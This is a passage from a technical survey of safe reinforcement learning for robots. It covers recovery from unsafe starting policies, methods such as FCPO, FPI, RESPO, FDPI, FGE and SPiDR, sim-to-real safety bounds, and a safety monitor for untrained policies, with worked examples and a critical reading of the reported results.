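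In one of their experiments, with a simulated two-wheeled robot, they found it difficult to construct a safe first policy other than one that gives no inputs, so they initialised the policy at random, which usually made it unsafe. RL-SGF recovered quickly, and 99.83% of its policies during training were safe, compared with 99.72% for CPO and 2% and 83% for the two primal-dual versions. RL-SGF also earned more reward than the other methods.

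Training lasted 4,000 updates with 200 episodes each, so 0.17% is about seven unsafe policies and 1,400 episodes. That is very few for a simulation, but on a real robot even this small percentage could mean weeks of unsafe driving.

### Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the penalty of P3O with the trust region of CPO. Its algorithm, FCPO, maximises predicted reward minus σ times the total predicted excess, while keeping the new policy within the trust region. Because the excess appears only as a penalty, this problem always has a solution, even when the trust region contains no feasible policy and CPO's problem has no solution. The same rule therefore covers recovery and ordinary training.

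The program solves this problem by repeatedly updating the policy, then its estimate of how much violation to accept, then a multiplier. Sun and colleagues point out that the resulting weight on cost behaves like a PID controller.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a large enough σ, the total violation never increases from any starting policy, and a feasible policy stays feasible. But the theorem covers an idealised algorithm that subtracts a worst-case error from every prediction and knows the necessary quantities exactly. They write that this version may take very small steps, so the program they tested uses a trust region and PPO's objective instead. Their bound for the trust-region version contains the same error term as CPO's, plus any violation the update allowed.

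FCPO was compared with four other methods on eight simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. For every method, a model was trained with one random seed and evaluated with ten others. The table shows average reward and cost for CPO, P3O and FCPO.

| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | P3O reward | P3O cost | FCPO reward | FCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 87.0 | 15.0 | 56.1 | 1.0 | 96.2 | 13.7 |
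| CarCircle | 37.3 | 64.7 | 37.3 | 64.7 | 38.7 | 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 20.0 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 27.9 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 22.5 | 30.3 | −0.1 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,031 | 14.3 | 2,790 | 7.1 | 3,336 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844 | 21.0 | 1,899 | 27.8 | 3,053 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 | 26.7 | 21.1 | 42.9 | 147.4 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 | 0.2 | 5,986 | 285.8 | 6,620 | 5.9 |

FCPO earned the highest reward in all eight tasks and met the cost limit in six, while CPO met it in four and P3O in three. In the two Goal tasks, FCPO exceeded the limit and had the highest cost of the five methods, so its higher reward there is not evidence that it is a better method. Raising σ from 5 to 40 made little difference in these tasks, and the average cost stayed above 27. The figures for CPO and P3O in CarCircle are identical, including the standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

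The comparison also doesn't test the claim about starting policies separately. Sun and colleagues compare final policies and don't vary how far the starting policy exceeds the cost limit. FCPO's advantage could come from its penalty, from how it adjusts the weight on cost, or from PPO. A better test would start every method at several levels of excess cost and count the violations until each policy became feasible.

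### Budgets that start loose

Another approach is to start with a looser budget so that the starting policy is feasible. If the robot's first budget is 70 contacts instead of 25, its untrained network has a slack of 10, and even a barrier method can be used. The engineers then tighten the budget during training. But if they lower it from 70 to 50 while the policy still averages 55, the policy is infeasible again.

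*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) adjusts the cost budget according to the learner's progress. Training alternates between two stages. The first maximises reward within the current budget. The second minimises cost without letting the reward fall below the level just reached, and the resulting cost becomes the next budget. If this process settles at the wrong cost, a third stage moves the budget towards the target and, if necessary, moves the policy to the nearest one that meets the new budget.

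Ma and colleagues don't aim for safe exploration. They accept violations during training because they expect a learner with more freedom at the start to find better policies. They compared their adaptive budget with a budget schedule fixed in advance, using a four-legged robot with eight costs. Both methods used IPO for the updates, and both satisfied the constraints. The adaptive budget earned a normalised reward of 0.93, the fixed schedule earned 0.86, and IPO with a constant budget earned 0.85. The fixed schedule gave almost no benefit over a constant budget because it lost reward as the budget tightened, which the second stage of the adaptive method is designed to prevent.

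On four simulated navigation tasks with a cost target of 25, the average costs of the final policies were:

| Method | CarGoal | CarCircle | PointGoal | PointCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive budget | 26.9 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 1.1 |
| IPO | 27.5 | 26.8 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 21.0 | 151.6 | 33.5 | 92.0 |
| CPO | 27.7 | 35.1 | 26.4 | 12.9 |
| CRPO | 30.4 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 109.1 |

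Ma and colleagues count the cost closest to the target of 25 as the best, even when it is above 25. If 25 is treated as a limit instead, the adaptive budget met it in two tasks, CRPO in none, and each of the other methods in one. Some of the averages also come from runs that differed widely. For example, CRPO's standard deviation in PointCircle was 106.

In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) present a learner, SIM, that labels its own episodes as good or bad. An episode is good if it stays within the cost limit and earns enough reward, and bad otherwise. The policy learns to imitate the good episodes and avoid the bad ones. The cost limit stays fixed, but the reward threshold rises as the policy improves.

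Hoang and colleagues prove that this can turn an infeasible policy into a feasible one. If every episode over the limit counts as bad, a policy that never produces a bad episode must be feasible. They acknowledge that such a policy may not exist, since chance can push an episode over the limit whatever the agent does. A bad starting policy also produces few good episodes to imitate. If the robot's contacts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, only about one episode in 4,300 stays within the limit of 25.

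They also analyse a weaker rule, under which an episode counts as bad only if its cost is above the current policy's average and its reward is no better than that policy's average. Removing such episodes can't raise the average cost or lower the average reward. This rule would give the untrained robot many more usable episodes, and repeating it would have much the same effect as gradually tightening the budget.

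### Violations during recovery

Even when recovery goes to plan and the violation falls steadily, the total violation can be large. In several of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 steps of data per update, which would be 50 episodes for the wheeled robot. If the excess falls from 35 contacts in steps of 2.8, the 13 policies before the robot meets its budget make about 11,700 more contacts than the budget allows. With the same number of episodes per update, FISAR's smoother decline of 2% would lead to about 87,500 excess contacts.

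Using fewer episodes per update would reduce the number of contacts but make the gradient estimates noisier. The robot might then need more updates, or an update might raise the cost.

### When the cost stops falling too early

All the gradient methods assume that some small change to the policy lowers the cost, but this can be false at an infeasible policy. Suppose the robot drives between two rows of boxes and averages 40 contacts. If it steers slightly further left or right, it hits more boxes, so the cost gradient is zero. A long detour round both rows would reduce the average to 10, but no small change to the policy leads towards it.

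Each method fails differently there. As CPO approaches this point, its predicted reduction √(2δs) shrinks towards zero, but the recovery step still goes to the edge of the trust region, in a direction determined mostly by noise. Under a primal-dual method, the multiplier keeps growing because the excess persists. The conditions in FISAR and RL-SGF have no solution. FCPO may stay where it is, with the violation remaining at 15 contacts, which is consistent with its theorem that the violation never increases.

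Sun, Kim and How suspect that something similar happened to the primal-dual method in their navigation test, which settled on a policy that didn't meet the constraints. Restarting from different random weights or using a policy that tries more varied actions may help. Neither guarantees a feasible policy, and both cause more violations on a real system.

The cost signal can also be too sparse to learn from. If the robot hits something in only one episode out of a hundred, most batches contain almost no information about how to avoid collisions. Achiam and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state to the cost, so that near misses also count. They added this term mainly as a safety margin, but note that it also smooths sparse constraints.

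### Conflicting constraints

Achiam and colleagues give their recovery step only for a single constraint, as do *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* and *ACPO*. With two constraints, a step that reduces one violation could increase the other. For example, a robot may have to limit both its contacts and its energy use, and slow, careful steering could reduce contacts but use more energy.

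FCPO adds the violations together. If an update reduces contacts from 35 over budget to 30 but raises energy from its limit to 3 units over, the total falls from 35 to 33, so the update counts as progress. The result depends on the units, because if energy were measured in a unit a thousand times smaller, the 3 would become 3,000 and the total would rise. Ma and colleagues also add up the costs that exceed their budgets in their experiment with the four-legged robot, but all those budgets have the same value.

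FISAR requires each violation to shrink separately. Sun, Kim and How state that this is always possible if there are fewer constraints than weights in the network, which is true of almost any neural network. But their calculation also requires independent cost gradients. If every change that reduces contacts increases energy use in proportion, no update reduces both violations, however many weights the network has. The engineers must then decide which constraint matters more, or accept that the learner can't recover by small steps.

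### Learning to do nothing

The easiest way to reduce contacts is often to move less. If contacts fell in proportion to speed, the robot could meet its budget by slowing to 40% of its original speed, without learning to recognise any hazards. Its policy would then be feasible, but driving faster would increase contacts again until it learned to steer around hazards.

Several experiments show this kind of failure. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged agent had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. A fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very large violations, while a penalty of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn any reward. In Sun and colleagues' CarGoal task, P3O met the cost limit and was the safest of the five methods, but its reward was −0.1.

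A quick recovery may teach the agent to avoid its task. Keeping some reward in the recovery step, as *ACPO* does, makes this less likely, and so does starting with a loose budget. But both let the policy stay over budget for longer, which leads to more violations.

### Recovery in a simulator

Defenders of these methods usually argue that training takes place in a simulator, where the 11,700 excess contacts harm nobody. Ma and colleagues take this position when they judge only the final policy. This argument is a good answer to the objection about violations during recovery.

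Training in a simulator leaves the other problems in place, because they affect the final policy. A learner that stalls at 40 contacts has still failed, and a robot that has learned to stand still is no more useful. Simulated runs also do not reliably end within budget. Ma and colleagues report 20 average costs for the navigation tasks, and only five are 25 or less. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of five methods on eight tasks, 19 of the 40 average costs are 25 or less.

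A small excess may not matter in a benchmark, but it does if the final policy will be the starting policy for safe exploration on a real machine. A policy that averages 27 contacts in the simulator would exceed a limit of 25 on the real machine even if the simulator were perfect. Engineers can train with a stricter budget, perhaps 20 contacts, to leave some room for errors in both the algorithm and the simulator. That margin would not have been enough for the robot that averaged 20 contacts in simulation and 30 on a real floor.

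## Learning which states can be kept safe when feasibility is unknown

The wheeled robot's untrained network averages 60 contacts per episode across all the places where the robot may start. From a few of them, such as an empty corner where the network happens to steer in circles, the robot may never touch anything. Recovery methods treat such a policy as infeasible until its overall average falls within the budget. If engineers instead look for the states from which the policy is safe, even a bad starting policy may have a small feasible region that the learner can try to enlarge.

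Asking which states can be kept safe suits constraints that must hold at every step, so most methods in this section set no violation budget and count any contact with an unsafe state as a violation. Unlike SafeOpt and its successors, they don't certify a state before the agent visits it. The agent learns the boundary of the region that can be kept safe largely by crossing it, so it doesn't need a starting point known to be safe, but its exploration isn't safe.

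### Feasibility functions

A policy is safe from a state only if it satisfies the constraint at every later step, and a program can't check infinitely many steps. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) replaces these checks with a feasibility function, whose value at a state is zero or less if the policy never violates the constraint from there and positive otherwise.

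One example is the constraint decay function,

F(x) = γ^N(x)

where γ is the discount factor and N(x) is the number of steps from state x until the first violation. With γ = 0.9, a state one step from a collision has a value of 0.9, and a state ten steps away has a value of 0.35. If no collision ever comes, N is infinite and F is 0.

F is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and γ × F(next state) in any other, so the program can compute F without following the policy for ever. It can start from arbitrary guesses and apply this rule repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

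Another feasibility function adds up all future violations, discounting later ones. Its values differ from those of the constraint decay function, but both are zero in exactly the same states, so they describe the same region.

### Feasible policy iteration

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, feasible policy iteration (FPI), repeats three steps. In policy evaluation, it computes the future reward that the current policy earns from each state. In region identification, it computes F and marks the states where F is zero as the region. In policy improvement, it picks, for each state inside the region, the action with the highest future reward among those that lead to another state in the region; for each state outside, it ignores reward and picks the action that leads to the lowest F.

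Suppose the robot drives along a corridor with five positions. Position 1 is the dock, where it can stay or move to 2. From 2 it can return to 1, go on to 3 or drive into a box. From 3 it can return to 2 or go on to 4, the top of a slippery ramp, from which it slides to 5 and then into a wall whatever it does. The starting policy stays at the dock, but it drives into the box from 2 and onto the ramp from 3. With γ = 0.9, two updates give:

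| Position | Starting move | F | Move after update 1 | F | Move after update 2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 0 | Stay | 0 | To 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Into the box | 0.9 | To 1 | 0 | To 1 | 0 |
| 3 | To 4 | 0.73 | To 4 | 0.73 | To 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Slides to 5 | 0.81 | Slides to 5 | 0.81 | Slides to 5 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Slides into the wall | 0.9 | Slides into the wall | 0.9 | Slides into the wall | 0.9 |

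At the start, the region contains only the dock. The first update adds position 2, because the robot can return to the dock from there. At position 3, the program compares F at position 2 (0.9) with F at position 4, the ramp (0.81), and picks the ramp because the collision comes one step later. This is a mistake, because the robot can still avoid a collision from position 2 but not from the ramp. It happens because F at position 2 is still based on what the starting policy does there. By the second update, F at position 2 has fallen to 0, so the robot turns back from position 3. The region now contains positions 1, 2 and 3, and no policy could add another.

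The robot can earn more reward as the region grows. Suppose it earns 1 each time it arrives at position 2 and 3 each time it arrives at position 3. In the first update, it must stay at the dock, since any other move would leave the region. In the second, it can shuttle between 1 and 2 and earn 0.5 per step on average. In a third, it could shuttle between 2 and 3 and earn 2 per step.

### Why the region can only grow

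Under the new policy, every action taken inside the region leads to another state in the region, and none of those states violates the constraint. An agent that starts in the region therefore stays there, so the new region contains the old one. The old policy's actions also meet this condition, so the program always has at least one valid choice. CPO lacks this guarantee because its problem may have no solution within the trust region.

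Outside the region, taking one new action and then following the old policy can't increase F, since the program chose the action with the lowest F. The same holds when the new policy also chooses the second action, then the third, and so on, so F never rises in any state. Yang and colleagues also prove that each update shrinks the largest gap between F and the best possible F by at least a factor of γ, whatever the starting policy. The starting policy can even be one that crashes from every state. The region is then empty at first, and the program applies the outside rule to every state.

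This result is stronger than those of the gradient methods. With those methods, a robot that drives between two rows of boxes can stop improving because no small change to its weights reduces contacts. FPI compares all the actions in every state and can change the chosen actions in all states at once.

However, the proofs assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions, and exact values for every state. A program with a complete model of the transitions can compute those values without running the robot, so the theorem is about planning. It shows that such a program doesn't need a good starting policy. A learner without a model has to estimate F from experience, which includes violations.

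### FPI with neural networks

For larger tasks, Yang and colleagues combine FPI with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common training algorithm that reuses stored experience and encourages varied actions. A network estimates F for each state and action. Its output is never exactly zero, so the program counts a state and action as feasible if the estimate is below 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, an estimate below 0.1 means the first violation is more than about 229 steps away. The approximation is sound only if every unsafe state leads to a violation sooner than that.

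Inside the estimated region, the program uses a logarithmic barrier, as IPO does. A barrier method must start from a feasible policy, and the previous policy qualifies because it is safe in its own region by definition. The program applies the logarithm only where the estimate is below 0.1, so it never takes the logarithm of a negative number. Everywhere else, it lowers F. The same untrained network can therefore be a valid start for a barrier method in some states and need recovery in others. But the estimates of F may be wrong, so the proof that the region only grows no longer applies.

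Yang and colleagues tested this version on four low-dimensional control tasks: following a car, keeping to a lane, swinging up a pendulum and flying a simulated quadrotor. They started each trained policy from a grid of states known to allow a safe solution. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
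|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI with SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| SAC with a handcrafted barrier | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |

FPI was the only method without a violation in any task. Its reward was also close to that of a controller that plans ahead with the true model, except in lane keeping, where its improvement over a random policy was about three quarters of that controller's. However, the percentages suggest that each task's grid had only about 15 to 24 starting states, which is too few to detect rare failures.

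On Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards, Yang and colleagues report near-zero violations and rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. These results also come from three training runs per task.

### Estimating the probability of a violation

A sharp boundary around the feasible region makes less sense when chance affects outcomes. If the robot's wheels occasionally slip, even the safest policy may have a small probability of a collision from almost any state. Almost no states would then be feasible under a strict definition that allows no chance of a collision.

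Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no question with a probability. For each state, their algorithm, RESPO, estimates the probability p that the agent will reach a violation under the safest available policy. It then maximises

(1 − p) × future reward − p × future cost

with a further condition, weighted by 1 − p, that the future cost must be zero. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this condition, so the total weight on cost is λ(1 − p) + p. With λ = 5, a state where p is 0.1 has a weight of 0.9 on reward and 4.6 on cost. If p is 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and 1.4, so cost counts for 14 times as much as reward instead of about 5 times. If p is 1, the learner ignores reward completely.

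The learner doesn't know the safest policy in advance. It trains a network to estimate p from the policy it has, and updates that network more slowly than the policy so that the estimate follows the policy's improvement. The multiplier changes more slowly still. When Ganai and colleagues made the estimate of p learn faster, it described the current, poorer policy. When they slowed it down, the multiplier could become very large before the estimate was useful. Both changes reduced reward. (The network's training rule also discounts distant violations, which makes its target the same as the constraint decay function. In practice, RESPO and FPI therefore estimate the same quantity but use it differently.)

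### How RESPO steers an agent back

Ganai and colleagues designed RESPO partly to fix a weakness in RCRL, which Dongjie Yu and co-workers published in 2022. Outside the feasible region, RCRL minimises the largest future violation. Suppose a robot has to scrape past a box with a force of 3 whichever way it turns. One route leads to open floor, and the other runs along a wall, which the robot scrapes with a force of 2 at every step. The largest violation is 3 on both routes, so RCRL does not favour the open floor. RESPO adds up all future violations, discounting later ones, and the total is far higher for the route along the wall.

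The discount factor γ must be close enough to 1 for this to work. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 10 now and none afterwards if it returns to the region, and a penalty of 1 at every step if it stays outside. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for staying outside add up to 100, so the robot returns. With γ = 0.8, they add up to only 5, so it stays outside.

Ganai and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, an infinite horizon and a high enough γ, the best policy for their objective re-enters the region whenever some policy can, and does so at the lowest possible discounted cost. Training might not find that policy, because their convergence theorem guarantees only a policy that no small change would improve. A robot stuck between two rows of boxes could therefore remain stuck.

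Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safe methods on six simulated tasks. RESPO usually earned the highest reward of the safe methods, and where it came second, the top method committed several times as many violations. In one task, RCRL earned slightly more reward but committed over three times as many violations. When they gave RCRL the new probability estimate but kept its worst-violation rule, costs stayed high, which suggests that the sum of costs is important and that the probability estimate isn't enough by itself. They leave limiting violations during training to future work.

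### The safety paradox

A learner that estimates the region F from experience needs examples of violations, but a safer policy produces fewer of them. As the policy improves, the learner's estimate of F gets worse, so it misjudges which actions are safe and violations return. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

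Their theorem concerns a learner that runs the policy several times from one state and averages γ^N, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. It gives an upper bound on the expected error as a fraction of the true value. The bound rises with both the spread and the average of N. A second theorem gives conditions under which a safer policy has a larger spread in N, so that the bound rises as the policy gets safer.

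They illustrate this with a random walk. The agent moves one step towards a hazard with probability q and one step away otherwise. If the hazard is 10 steps away and q is 0.9, the agent takes 12.5 steps on average to reach it, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If q is 0.6, it takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. (The paper's formula for the variance contains the square of the distance, but the stages of the walk are independent, so the variance grows only in proportion to the distance. The figures here use the corrected formula.)

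With 100 runs and γ = 0.97, the theorem's bound on the error rises from about 2% to over 500% between these two cases. The actual standard error rises from 0.8% to 6%, so the bound greatly exaggerates the increase in this example. One of the bound's two terms doesn't shrink as the learner averages more runs, although the actual error does.

The theory also leaves out nearly safe policies, which matter most. It covers only states from which the policy is certain to violate the constraint eventually, and the second theorem requires each step to have at least a 50% chance of bringing the agent closer to danger. A nearly safe policy doesn't meet these conditions in most states. It is still plausible that rare violations are hard to learn from, but for nearly safe policies the evidence has to come from experiments.

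### A second policy that seeks violations

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), which adds to FPI a second policy trained to violate the constraint. When more than 95% of recent states look feasible, this dual policy collects half of the data. The total amount of data stays the same, so unsafe experience replaces some of the safe experience.

The dual policy visits different states and chooses different actions, which would bias the estimates for the main policy. FDPI corrects this with importance sampling, which gives less weight to experience that the main policy would rarely produce. If the dual policy is twice as likely as the main policy to choose each of ten successive actions, the data at the end of that sequence get a weight of (1/2)^10, or about 0.001, and contribute almost nothing to learning. FDPI therefore limits the KL divergence between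 the two policies. The dual policy enters hazards close to the main policy's route, where the learner most needs to know the boundary between states that can be kept safe and states that can't.

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 simulated tasks. In most of them, FDPI's stored data contained about ten times as many violations as FPI's, in which violations made up less than 1% of the data in nearly every task. They also measured the errors in the estimates of F in four tasks, and FDPI's errors clustered more tightly around zero than FPI's. The table shows the average number of violating steps per episode and the average reward near the end of training, over five runs.

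| Task | FPI violations | FDPI violations | FPI reward | FDPI reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

Violations fell by 85% in PointGoal, with little loss of reward. In PointPush the runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance, and a simple penalty method had slightly fewer violations, at 0.38. HalfCheetah had no violations to remove, so rare violations evidently don't always cause problems. Across all 14 tasks, FDPI had the lowest average cost of the nine methods in the main comparison, and its reward almost equalled the highest. This is good evidence that more examples of violations help, although the dual policy has to stay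 close. When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted KL divergence, the average cost over eight tasks rose twentyfold.

This remedy should be used only where violations are harmless. On a real floor, the dual policy would deliberately drive the robot into boxes while collecting half of the data, and would do so most often after the main policy had become safe. Yang and colleagues say they designed FDPI for simulators. For learning on a real system, they suggest combining it with methods that allow violations only in a model of the environment. That model must be accurate near the hazards, where a cautious robot collects the least data.

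### When some starting conditions are hopeless

FPI and RESPO are designed to make as many states safe as possible, but engineers often don't know for which states a safe policy exists. If a robot starts 1 metre from a wall at 2 metres per second and no policy can avoid a collision, training from that state is wasted. If it starts 2.1 metres away at the same speed, a policy that brakes immediately will avoid the wall. The learner can't easily tell these cases apart, because a policy that brakes too late hits the wall in both.

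A failed run shows only that one policy failed. Showing that a state is hopeless requires ruling out every policy, including those the learner hasn't tried. A success is much more informative, because one safe policy is enough to show that the state can be kept safe. Position 3 in the corridor still led to a collision after the first FPI update. A learner that labelled it hopeless at that point would have been wrong, and might never have corrected the error if it had stopped training there.

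A calculation can sometimes prove that no policy can keep a state safe, as it does for the robot 1 metre from the wall. FPI with exact tables can also prove this, because it converges to the largest region that can be kept safe. A neural network's failure to keep a state safe, even after a million episodes, does not prove that no policy could.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) addresses this problem for starting conditions in general, which may include the weather or the strength of the brakes as well as the initial state. One common approach to robust training lets an adversary pick the worst condition for the current policy. If no policy can stay safe under some conditions, the adversary picks those, and the learner gets no indication of how to improve because every policy fails equally. Sampling conditions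 uniformly avoids this but gives the learner little practice with rare, difficult ones.

### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), a method by So and colleagues, keeps a list of every starting condition from which some policy has been safe during training. A condition stays on the list even if a later policy fails there. FGE then trains a classifier network to predict whether a condition is feasible. The training data combine listed conditions, all labelled safe, with recent runs, labelled by their outcome.

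Suppose the current policy always fails in a listed condition that is equally common in both sources. If listed conditions make up 80% of the mixture, an ideal classifier scores this condition 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 still marks it as feasible. A hopeless condition never receives a safe label, so its ideal score is 0. A real network generalises from nearby conditions, so it may score a hopeless condition above 0.

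The classifier doesn't separate hopeless conditions from difficult ones that no policy has solved yet, because neither has a safe label. FGE therefore continues to try both. It draws training conditions from three sources:

- the original range of conditions
- conditions that the classifier marks as infeasible, in case the improved policy can now solve them
- conditions that the classifier marks as feasible but where the current policy is likely to fail

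In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to avoid falling into a gap between two platforms. The robot soon learned to stay safe on flat ground, so FGE stopped exploring there and eventually used a third of its samples on the gap. By the end of training, the robot could recover from the gap. It never learned to do so when trained with a competing method that favoured conditions where the method's estimates disagreed.

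So and colleagues report that, in tasks from the MuJoCo simulator, FGE covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. When they removed deliberate attempts at conditions marked infeasible, coverage fell substantially on a driving task. Without practice on conditions it had already solved, the policy lost the ability to solve more of the easy ones, and training became unstable.

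The coverage figures have the same limitation as the classifier. Because the true set of feasible conditions in these tasks is unknown, So and colleagues count a condition as feasible if at least one of the methods they tested made it safe. Any other condition is excluded, even if a better policy could make it safe. The figures are still useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure how much of the truly feasible set FGE found.

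FGE also assumes that transitions are deterministic. If the robot's wheels can slip and it has only a 10% chance of avoiding the wall under some condition, one lucky run would put that condition on the list permanently. The learner would have to repeat each condition many times to estimate the probability of success. A policy that fails once in every 20 runs on average would still have about a 60% chance of ten safe runs in a row.

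## Obtaining a first safe policy and checking it

Recovery methods and feasible policy iteration learn from violations, so they should be run in a simulator. Learning on a real machine without violations requires a starting policy that is already safe. Engineers can build one by hand, copy it from demonstrations, learn it from logged data or train it in a simulator. They must then check whether it is safe.

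### Controllers, demonstrations and logs

A hand-built controller is the simplest source, and it can be very crude. One experiment in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* used a backup policy that does nothing except brake. A simulated robot had practised reaching a goal and then had to reach one half the size. With braking as its backup, a learner that started from the practised policy stayed within the constraint, but it learned more slowly than a learner that also used the practised policy as its backup. Learners that started from scratch failed to solve the task in 200 episodes with either backup. Braking can prevent collisions, but it doesn't lead the robot to the goal. (The two successful learners also used different algorithms, so the backup may not explain the whole difference.)

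Learning a safe first policy from demonstrations requires an operator who can already do the task safely and a policy that copies the operator accurately. If the copied policy makes a mistake in 1% of steps, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about ten mistakes. Each can take the robot somewhere the operator never went, and the demonstrations don't show how to get back. A careful operator's demonstrations show especially few recoveries because they contain few near misses.

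Logged data have the same gap, and the usual remedy is to penalise the policy for straying beyond the data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* used this method to obtain first policies for a simulated navigation task, with 2 million logged steps, and for a real race car, with 25,000. At 60 steps per second, the race car log covers about seven minutes of driving. But a policy trained in a simulator drove the car to collect that log, so the log depended on an earlier policy that was fit to drive.

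### Training in an inaccurate simulator

A learner can violate safety constraints as often as it needs to in a simulator, but the resulting policy may fail on the real machine. The usual precaution is domain randomization, which trains one policy across many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as mass or motor strength, and limits the policy's average safety cost across them.

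*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows by example that domain randomization isn't enough to ensure safety. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the budget allows it to enter a costly but rewarding state in at most 60% of episodes. In every version of the simulator, action A leads there in 60% of episodes and action B in 50%. In reality, both figures are 10 percentage points higher. Domain randomization chooses A, which is exactly on budget in the simulator but leads to the costly state in 70% of real episodes. Adding more variety to the simulator doesn't necessarily help. In the paper's race-car task, the policy was still unsafe after the range of the throttle setting was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

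They prove a bound on the difference:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ/(1 − γ) × L × average error

Here γ is the discount factor, and the error is the distance between the simulated and the real next state, averaged over the steps the policy takes in the simulator. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. Suppose moving the wheeled robot by 10 centimetres changes its expected future contacts by at most 1, so L is 10 per metre. If the simulator misplaces the robot by 1 centimetre per step and γ is 0.99, the bound allows 99 × 10 × 0.01, or about 10 extra contacts. A policy that averages 20 discounted contacts in simulation could therefore average about 30 on a real floor.

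SPiDR adds an allowance for this error to the cost at each step, then trains with any ordinary algorithm for constrained tasks. Because the true error is unknown, SPiDR estimates it at each step by simulating the next state in several random versions of the simulator, measuring the variance of the results, and multiplying that variance by a weight, λ.

As and colleagues prove that if the allowance is at least as large as the worst error requires, a policy that meets the budget in training also meets it in reality. Disagreement is an imperfect guide to that error, because all versions of the simulator can share the same mistake. A second theorem therefore assumes that reality lies close to the average simulator and that the next state always varies by some minimum amount. Even then, the bound includes a term for the remaining gap between reality and the average simulator, which more simulations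 can't reduce. A large enough λ covers this gap, but the λ required depends on the gap's size, which the engineers can't measure in the simulator.

In practice, As and colleagues chose λ on the real machine. They picked a range in which the allowance was about as large as the cost, started with the highest value, and lowered it until the measured cost approached the budget. This order is sensible because the cost approaches the budget from below. The first run is safe only if the highest value is high enough, and they rely on the engineers' knowledge of the simulator for that.

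As and colleagues tested each policy on real machines, with five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1's cost was the number of steps in which any joint came near the end of its range. SPiDR stayed within budget on both machines, while domain randomization far exceeded it on both, although its policies had met it in simulation. On the car, domain randomization also earned less reward, because its faster policies often overshot the goal.

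Lowering the budget in simulation didn't work as well. On the car, it reduced the real cost but never by enough, even with a simulated budget of zero. The training algorithm failed to meet that budget. A fixed margin also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, whereas SPiDR's allowance is largest where the simulators' predictions differ most, such as when a cart is balancing a pole almost upright.

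A test between two simulators was harder in one respect, because the training simulator left out the forces on the car's tyres and no choice of its settings could reproduce the test conditions. SPiDR was the only one of the four methods to stay within budget. This suggests that disagreement between versions of a simulator can be a useful warning even when they all omit the same forces, although this isn't guaranteed.

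### A monitor for an untrained policy

Engineers who have an exact simulator don't need a safe first policy. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces S-3PO, which places a monitor between an untrained policy and the robot. The monitor tries each proposed action in a black-box simulator, which returns the next state without revealing any equations, and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

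The monitor uses a safety index that is positive when the robot is in danger. For a robot approaching a wall, a simple index is its stopping distance minus its distance from the wall. Suppose the robot is 2.1 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and needs 2 metres to stop. The index is then −0.1. If the policy's output is to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the index would be 0.31 after a tenth of a second, and the robot could no longer avoid the wall. The monitor instead makes the robot brake at about half strength, which brings the index to zero.

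A policy protected this way never encounters danger, so it may not learn to avoid it. S-3PO therefore assigns the policy an "imaginary cost", the index after the proposed action minus the index after the correction, which is 0.31 here. Training reduces the largest imaginary cost in an episode to zero. Sun and colleagues prove that a policy with no imaginary cost stays safe and behaves the same when the monitor is removed, so the robot needs the model only during training.

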